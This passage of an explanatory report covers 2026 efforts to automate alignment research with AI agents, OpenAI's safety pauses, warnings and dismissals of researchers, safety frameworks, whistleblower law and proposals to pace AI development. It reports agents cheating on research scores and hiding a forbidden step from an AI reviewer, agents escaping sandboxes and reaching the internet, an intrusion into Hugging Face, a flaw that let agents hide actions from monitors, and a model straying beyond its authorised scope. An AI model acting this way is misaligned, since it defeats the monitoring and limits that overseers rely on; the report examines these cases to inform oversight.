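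Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because each person had up to eight hours to write a proposal and could not test and revise it, while the agents could learn from every result. The agents' best score was also the highest of about 150, so some of it is luck. If 150 equally good methods each received a noisy score, the highest would be about 2.6 standard deviations above their true quality. A fair comparison would let the researchers run as many experiments as the agents, then retest the best methods from both groups.

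A second result is closer to how companies might use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for the early version of Opus 4.8. The retrained model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. But the agent had used this audit to choose its method, so the score is weaker evidence than a score on a test the agent had never seen. The audit also covered only those ten faults.

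### AI agents on open questions

Agents did much worse when they had no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model and a separate budget for experiments. The original papers' authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

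The agents did all the engineering for their experiments except for one software bug, which the researchers had to fix. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in endless errors.

But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible ideas, then dropped them after small, weak experiments. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both left more than half of their AI budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of rethinking the research.

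Two papers are a small sample, and the graders, who knew that AI had written them, may have preferred their own approach. However, a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems. Both this study and the main experiment by Chen and colleagues used Opus 4.8, so the model cannot explain the contrast. The task is the more likely explanation. Agents do well when they can try a method, get a reliable score within the hour and try again, but do badly when they have to decide what would count as an answer.

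OpenAI's agents also needed human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully, according to OpenAI data reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). If that was also true in October, when agents succeeded at 35% of such tasks, they completed fewer than 18% without help.

### Faster safety research, faster capability research

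Automation closes the gap between safety and capability only if it speeds up safety research more, and there are good reasons to expect it to speed up capability research more instead. Many tasks in capability research can be scored quickly and automatically, and Chen and colleagues themselves worry that alignment may improve more slowly because feedback is harder to get. Companies also have a strong commercial motive to speed up capability research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's core business plan as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

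The best reply is that capability research has to wait for large training runs, which faster researchers can do little to shorten. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that research staff would have to work about five times as fast to double the overall pace of AI progress. Safety research that needs only short experiments could gain more from the same agents.

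Suppose capability research spends 60% of its time waiting for computers and safety research spends 20%, and AI makes everything else five times as fast. Capability research would then go 1.5 times as fast and safety research 2.8 times as fast. If a safety response used to take six months and capability used to double every four months, the ratio of response time to doubling time would fall from 1.5 to 0.8, so the response would finish before the next doubling. If the two percentages were swapped, the ratio would instead rise to 2.8.

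Automation will probably help some kinds of safety work more than others. Repairing a known fault takes short experiments, so automation should help a great deal. It will help less with slow studies, such as trials with human volunteers or tests of agents that work for days. Safety teams could benefit from starting slow studies early and using agents for the rest.

### Checking what the agents produce

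Agents can produce results faster than experts can check them. Chen and colleagues' agents wrote up 1,601 methods, which would take an expert about 40 working weeks to check at an hour each. A more worrying problem is that the expert might miss errors. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment research includes important tasks with no clear measure of success. Automated work on these tasks could contain systematic errors that both people and AI miss, leading a company to believe wrongly that its next model was safe. This could happen even if the AI was not trying to deceive anyone.

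The reply is fairly convincing for measurable faults, because experts can build a good set of tests once, use it on thousands of methods, and then read only the few that score best. AI reviewers may help with open-ended work too. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted either paper and found many of the flaws that the human experts found.

Suppose agents produce 100 results, of which 10 are sound, and an expert can check five a week. Checking them all would take 20 weeks. If an AI reviewer removes 80% of the unsound results and keeps all the sound ones, 28 remain, and the expert needs less than six weeks. But nobody knows yet whether AI reviewers can do this. The reviewers in that study were given only bad papers, so they may reject everything. Screening also won't catch an error that both the AI reviewer and the expert miss.

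Automation therefore seems ready for work on faults that researchers can already measure. It is much less ready to test a claim such as "this model has no hidden goals", because the hard part is deciding what evidence would be enough.

### Using a model that may not be trustworthy

An AI system with bad intentions could sabotage the research meant to correct it or pass its faults on to the next model. The Decoder reports that Anthropic is unsure whether alignment would hold if AI systems built their own successors, because rare faults could compound. If each new model had a 5% chance of acquiring a serious, unnoticed fault, the chance of at least one such fault after ten models would be about 40%.

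Dishonest research by AI agents is already a minor problem. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of their agents' attempts. Mostly, the agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, but some tried to hide a forbidden step from the AI reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result. However, the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and a more capable model with a stronger motive might tamper with the scoring.

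Researchers don't have to trust an agent if they can test what it makes. Chen and colleagues kept the final test where the agents could not read it, inspected the agents' code with a monitor that ran on the same model, and scored the results with a separate program. A company can also give the work to an older, better-understood model. These precautions work well for a repair that people can test independently, but less well for advice about which dangers to study, since an agent could do harm by leaving out a danger.

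The Sonnet 5 experiment is an early trial of using one model to align a stronger one, but the two were nearly equal in ability. They scored 156 and 158 on Epoch's index, and the best score rises by about 14 points a year, so the gap is less than two months of progress. A more informative trial would use a model at least a year older than the one it trains, because people would have had that much longer to find the older model's faults.

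## Who can hold a model back

Researchers can find a danger and work out how to reduce it, but they rarely have the authority to hold a model back. That decision usually belongs to executives, who also have release dates to meet. Companies have written policies for when safety concerns conflict with those dates, and events at OpenAI in 2026 tested some of them.

### How a warning travels

At OpenAI, a warning may have to pass through four groups. A researcher notices a problem and tells a safety or security team. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff from across the company, weighs the evidence and recommends safeguards. Senior executives accept or reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees their decision and can delay a release.

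In June 2026, one warning on this route got no further than the people on call, who decided that a cyber test could continue. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which carries a New York Times report, describes another that reached top executives. Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees emailed the executives to say that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said no new security measures followed.

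An OpenAI spokesman said the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. The Times had seen the messages, so its account doesn't rely only on memory, though the newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright.

OpenAI also responded unevenly to warnings from outsiders. In July, the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into the company's systems. OpenAI's head of information security called it "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Another group's report about a flaw that exposed users' chats made no progress until one of its researchers contacted friends at OpenAI.

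If executives write a board committee's briefings, they may leave out warnings they have dismissed, and the committee can't act on warnings it hasn't heard. Members of Congress had a similar problem with OpenAI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, describes a letter in which 20 House Democrats complain that the company's reply to an earlier letter left out the two employees' warnings.

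Staff can sometimes bypass the usual channels. A Wall Street Journal report published in Hindustan Times, *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, describes a proposal that the safety researcher Mikita Balesni and some colleagues wrote in August. It asked companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. Balesni said he discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive.

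A direct channel could make serious warnings much more likely to reach the board. If a warning must get past four people, with an 80% chance at each, it has only a 41% chance of reaching the board. Adding a direct channel that works half the time would raise that chance to about 70%, provided the two channels fail for different reasons.

Under OpenAI's half-hour rule for its monitors' most serious alerts, the teams on call can pause an activity without first persuading an executive. But the rule covers only activities that are already running, and a company gives up far more by delaying a major release than by stopping one test.

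### What safety frameworks promise

Most leading developers publish a safety framework that says which dangers they will test for and what they will do if they find them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

In a good framework, as they describe it, a company first states how much risk it will accept, then pairs each measure of danger with a measure of protection. For example, a company might promise that if a model can complete half of its attacks on a practice network, the company's filters will catch 99% of harmful requests. If the company can't reach the required level of protection, it pauses development or release. Outsiders could check a promise like this because both numbers are public before anyone tests the model.

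Real frameworks fell well short of that. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like a pause, and they often did not make clear who had the final say or could veto a decision.

Governance scores were especially uneven. The median company scored 0% for having an executive whose main job is managing risk, while Anthropic scored 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for internal audit. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median, which suggests that companies could make up much of the shortfall without new scientific advances.

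Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies had written down, so these percentages don't measure safety. A company may do more or less than it promises in writing. The benchmark also came from an earlier paper by some of the same team, and other experts might weight the criteria differently. The finding about vague language seems the most solid, because anyone can check it against the documents.

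Companies can also rewrite their promises. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approached the higher thresholds (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). It had good reason to, since the old framework had not prevented the summer's incidents. But a company under pressure could use a revision to loosen a rule it was about to break. Stelling and colleagues found that some earlier revisions had weakened commitments without a clear explanation. A published list of changes, with a reason for each, would help readers see whether a revision had improved the rules or weakened them.

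### When a rival keeps going

Anthropic once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Under the new policy, Anthropic does not have to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the world could end up less safe.

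OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar exception. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It promises to first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Anthropic's argument has some merit. A careful company that stops for a year may lose the staff, money and models it needs for safety research, while its customers move to a less careful competitor. But if every company may relax its rules when a rival does, a single careless developer can lower the standard for all of them. The exceptions also let each company judge its own position in the race, and each has a strong motive to conclude that it cannot stop. OpenAI's promise to announce any adjustment is a useful check because other developers and governments would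 at least know that the standard had fallen.

### When OpenAI held work back

Despite these exceptions, OpenAI stopped or delayed important work several times in 2026 without any law requiring it to.

| Work held back | Trigger | Duration | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | The Hugging Face intrusion | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
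| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | The intrusion, and signs that Astra might be at the Critical level | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements for the run |
| Training and internal use of the most capable models | A model reached the internet during training | 11 days, until 1 October | Security tests, repairs and tighter network limits |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers' concerns about the model | Open-ended | No end announced with the decision |

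In early August, OpenAI said it was slowing work on Astra. Axios wrote that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing work on one of its own models because of the model's hacking ability. OpenAI later said it had used smaller training runs to study the model's behaviour before restarting the largest run. This was a sensible use of the delay, because a small run can reveal a fault before the company repeats it at full scale.

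During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape from sandboxes and reach the internet. The company fixed these flaws and improved its monitoring before it resumed training, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

OpenAI announced on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is the strongest of the four cases, because the company gave up a planned release because of its own researchers' findings.

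In its two posts about the August pause, OpenAI did not name the executive or committee that decided on it, so it is hard to know whether safety staff could have imposed a pause against the executives' wishes, or whether the executives agreed only because an embarrassing incident had just become public. Employees told the Times that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its head of information security made many of the day-to-day security decisions.

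The training pauses were short compared with the pace of progress. If capability doubles every four months, a two-week delay leaves it about 8% lower than it would have been, and an 11-day delay about 6% lower. A company can accept pauses of this length to repair a known weakness. Pausing for the six months that a new set of hard tests might take would be a much larger sacrifice.

OpenAI also decided for itself when the work was safe to resume. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

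OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, but outsiders learned of it only when the company announced it on 23 October. In their letter of 29 October, the House Democrats still asked the company to maintain the pause until independent oversight was in place, although the pause had ended four weeks earlier.

### The dismissed researchers

OpenAI fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on the day training resumed. The date comes from The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. All three had spoken publicly about the dangers of AI, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion.

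The dispute grew out of a 1 September story in The Information, which reported that Astra used a new technique that made the model more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff suspected that the researchers had passed details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, and asked to see the researchers' personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers' chats with him on Signal, a messaging app, had been set to delete automatically.

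OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company adds that its investigation found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. It denies firing them, or anyone else, for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

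The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. Korbak told the Journal that disappearing messages are a basic security precaution in Silicon Valley. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and did not say which messages it meant. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss with Greenblatt his proposal on readable reasoning.

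Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem.

The public evidence does not settle who is right. A company can have good reasons not to publish the findings of a leak investigation, and a design that makes models more powerful is a secret worth protecting. But OpenAI's statement contains no details that anyone could check, and the researchers say they never received a written explanation. To settle the dispute, someone independent would have to see the messages and the company's rules, and report whether other staff who broke the same rules also lost their jobs.

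The dismissals can discourage warnings even if OpenAI was justified. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise concerns. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi expects the same effect whatever the truth turns out to be. OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter, including open discussion between its safety staff and outside researchers, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

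Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. Employees would then know which topics and messaging apps the company permits, and the company could point to a specific rule when it disciplined someone.

### Legal protection for staff who warn

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, protects employees of frontier model developers whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. A company may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the law, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with their directors at least once a quarter.

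That last requirement means a warning can get past executives who ignore it. But a quarter is a long time. If capability doubles every four months, it grows by about 70% in three.

The protection has two limits. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, so an employee who worries about poor monitoring may find it hard to know whether the danger is serious enough to count. The protection also doesn't cover reports to journalists or independent research groups such as METR, although they may understand a technical warning better than an attorney general's staff would.

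The House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive to promise not to fire staff who share safety information. They also want to know what the three researchers shared, with whom, and whether the company has dismissed anyone else for raising concerns. A promise would help, but the company could withdraw it, and a law is harder to undo.

### Audits and penalties

Governments have begun to turn voluntary frameworks into legal duties. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. Vague promises are hard to break, so companies may benefit from writing them. The maximum fine is also small. Anthropic spends that much on computing power about every half hour, at the rate given in its stock-market filing.

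In the European Union, developers can comply with part of the AI Act by signing a code of practice and giving the AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine a developer that refuses. This gives an outside body real power over a model's release in Europe, but much less over how a company trains and uses models internally.

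The United States relies more on voluntary commitments, such as the White House Accord of September 2026. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) called for mandatory independent audits, arguing that OpenAI had released Astra even though its reasoning was harder to monitor. Audits, including those the Massachusetts bill would require, can show that a company has broken its rules, but someone still needs the authority to stop the model when an audit finds a violation.

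### The case for pacing the whole industry

Many people who build frontier models think a single company cannot solve this problem. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of AI companies, warns that AI research may soon speed up beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development, but does not call for an immediate pause.

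The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic, Dario Amodei. Wang estimated that the signatories make up 8 to 10% of all staff at frontier companies, so the statement doesn't show what most employees think. But it does show that even people with a lot of influence over the pace of their own companies want help slowing down.

Two AI companies in a race may both continue even if both would prefer a joint pause. Suppose each loses 5 units from the dangers of the race if both continue, and 2 if both pause. If only one pauses, it loses 10 and its rival loses nothing. Each company then does better by continuing, whatever the other does, so both continue and lose 5. A penalty of more than 5 units for continuing would make pausing the better choice in every case, but only if an inspector could tell who was continuing.

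Amodei has argued that slowing capability growth could allow an extra year or two for work on alignment, interpretability and testing. The AI Futures Project has suggested four ways to slow that growth, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares them.

| Rule | The AI Futures Project's example | What an inspector has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power serves customers | That no chips train or improve models |
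| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | What the company really uses each share for |
| Delay in using new models for AI research | Nine months | Which models the company's researchers use |
| Limit on risk | 1% existential risk per company per month | The size of the risk itself |

The limit on risk targets what matters most, but no assessor can yet measure a monthly risk of 1%. METR and Anthropic struggled to agree even on how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. An inspector could check the other rules more easily, though a company might label ordinary product work as safety research. These rules also leave the resulting risk uncertain, because they set how a company uses its computers but not how much safety must result.

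### The objections

The most common objection to slowing AI development is that a rival country, usually China, would overtake the one that slowed down. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stood still. On these estimates, the leader would keep its lead through a pause of a few months but would probably lose it during a pause of several years. An agreement that included the rival would allow more time, but each country would need a way to detect secret training.

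Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, signed the statement but warned that pacing works only if countries do it together, and that implementing it badly could make things worse. For example, a rule could slow the companies that report honestly while others hide their work.

Delay has drawbacks even if nobody cheats. Customers wait longer for better medicines or software, and existing models stay in use with whatever faults they have. A pause temporarily removes the danger of moving to a stronger model, but Gan points out that the danger of operating the current one continues.

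### Why extra time has to be productive

In Gan's model, the value of a delay depends on what safety researchers achieve during it. A regulator promises that the monthly risk of catastrophe will never exceed a ceiling and that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late. The 12-month limit represents the lead over a rival. Development takes 18 months without regulation, so the company has at most 30 months.

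In the model's main example, the final AI system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows if nobody learned how to make it safer. Safety research therefore has to halve the danger log2(57) times, or about 5.8 times. If the company uses all its computing power for safety, one halving takes about 2.9 months, and the work takes at least 17.2 months. If research is less productive, the minimum time is

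17.2/a months

where a is its productivity as a fraction of the original assumption.

| Productivity of safety research | Minimum time | Within 30 months? |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 17 months | Yes |
| 75% | 23 months | Yes |
| 57% | 30 months | Only just |
| 50% | 34 months | No |
| 25% | 69 months | No |

If productivity is half what was assumed, no rule can meet both goals, so the regulator has to accept more danger or let the rival catch up. Even the "yes" rows are optimistic, because the company also needs some of its computing power to develop the model.

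Gan suggests that the company begin with safety research alone and then follow its original development plan. The delay sets the company back less than one might expect because computing power keeps growing. If it quadruples in a year, a company that starts development a year late can follow the same plan with one eighth of its computers instead of half, and use the rest for safety. The company can keep both promises this way if productivity is at least about 69% of the original assumption.

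At that minimum, a version of the plan that puts all the spare computing power into safety reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. However, customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, including everything from the first two. If safety research is as productive as first assumed, the cheapest version needs only 7.5 months of safety research at the start, and the five-year loss falls to 4.1%.

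The conclusion that a delay is worth little if researchers learn little from it does not depend on the percentages, which are not forecasts, as with Gan's other model. Amodei, whom Gan cites, thinks current models have greatly raised the productivity of safety research in the past few years. The experiments with AI agents support this for known faults, but much less for open questions.

A regulator who knew more about productivity could choose a shorter delay with more confidence. Companies could collect some of this evidence during the pauses they already take. Outside testers could record how often a model escapes its sandbox or evades its monitors before a pause, then repeat the tests afterwards with new methods of attack. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September would have been a good opportunity to do this.
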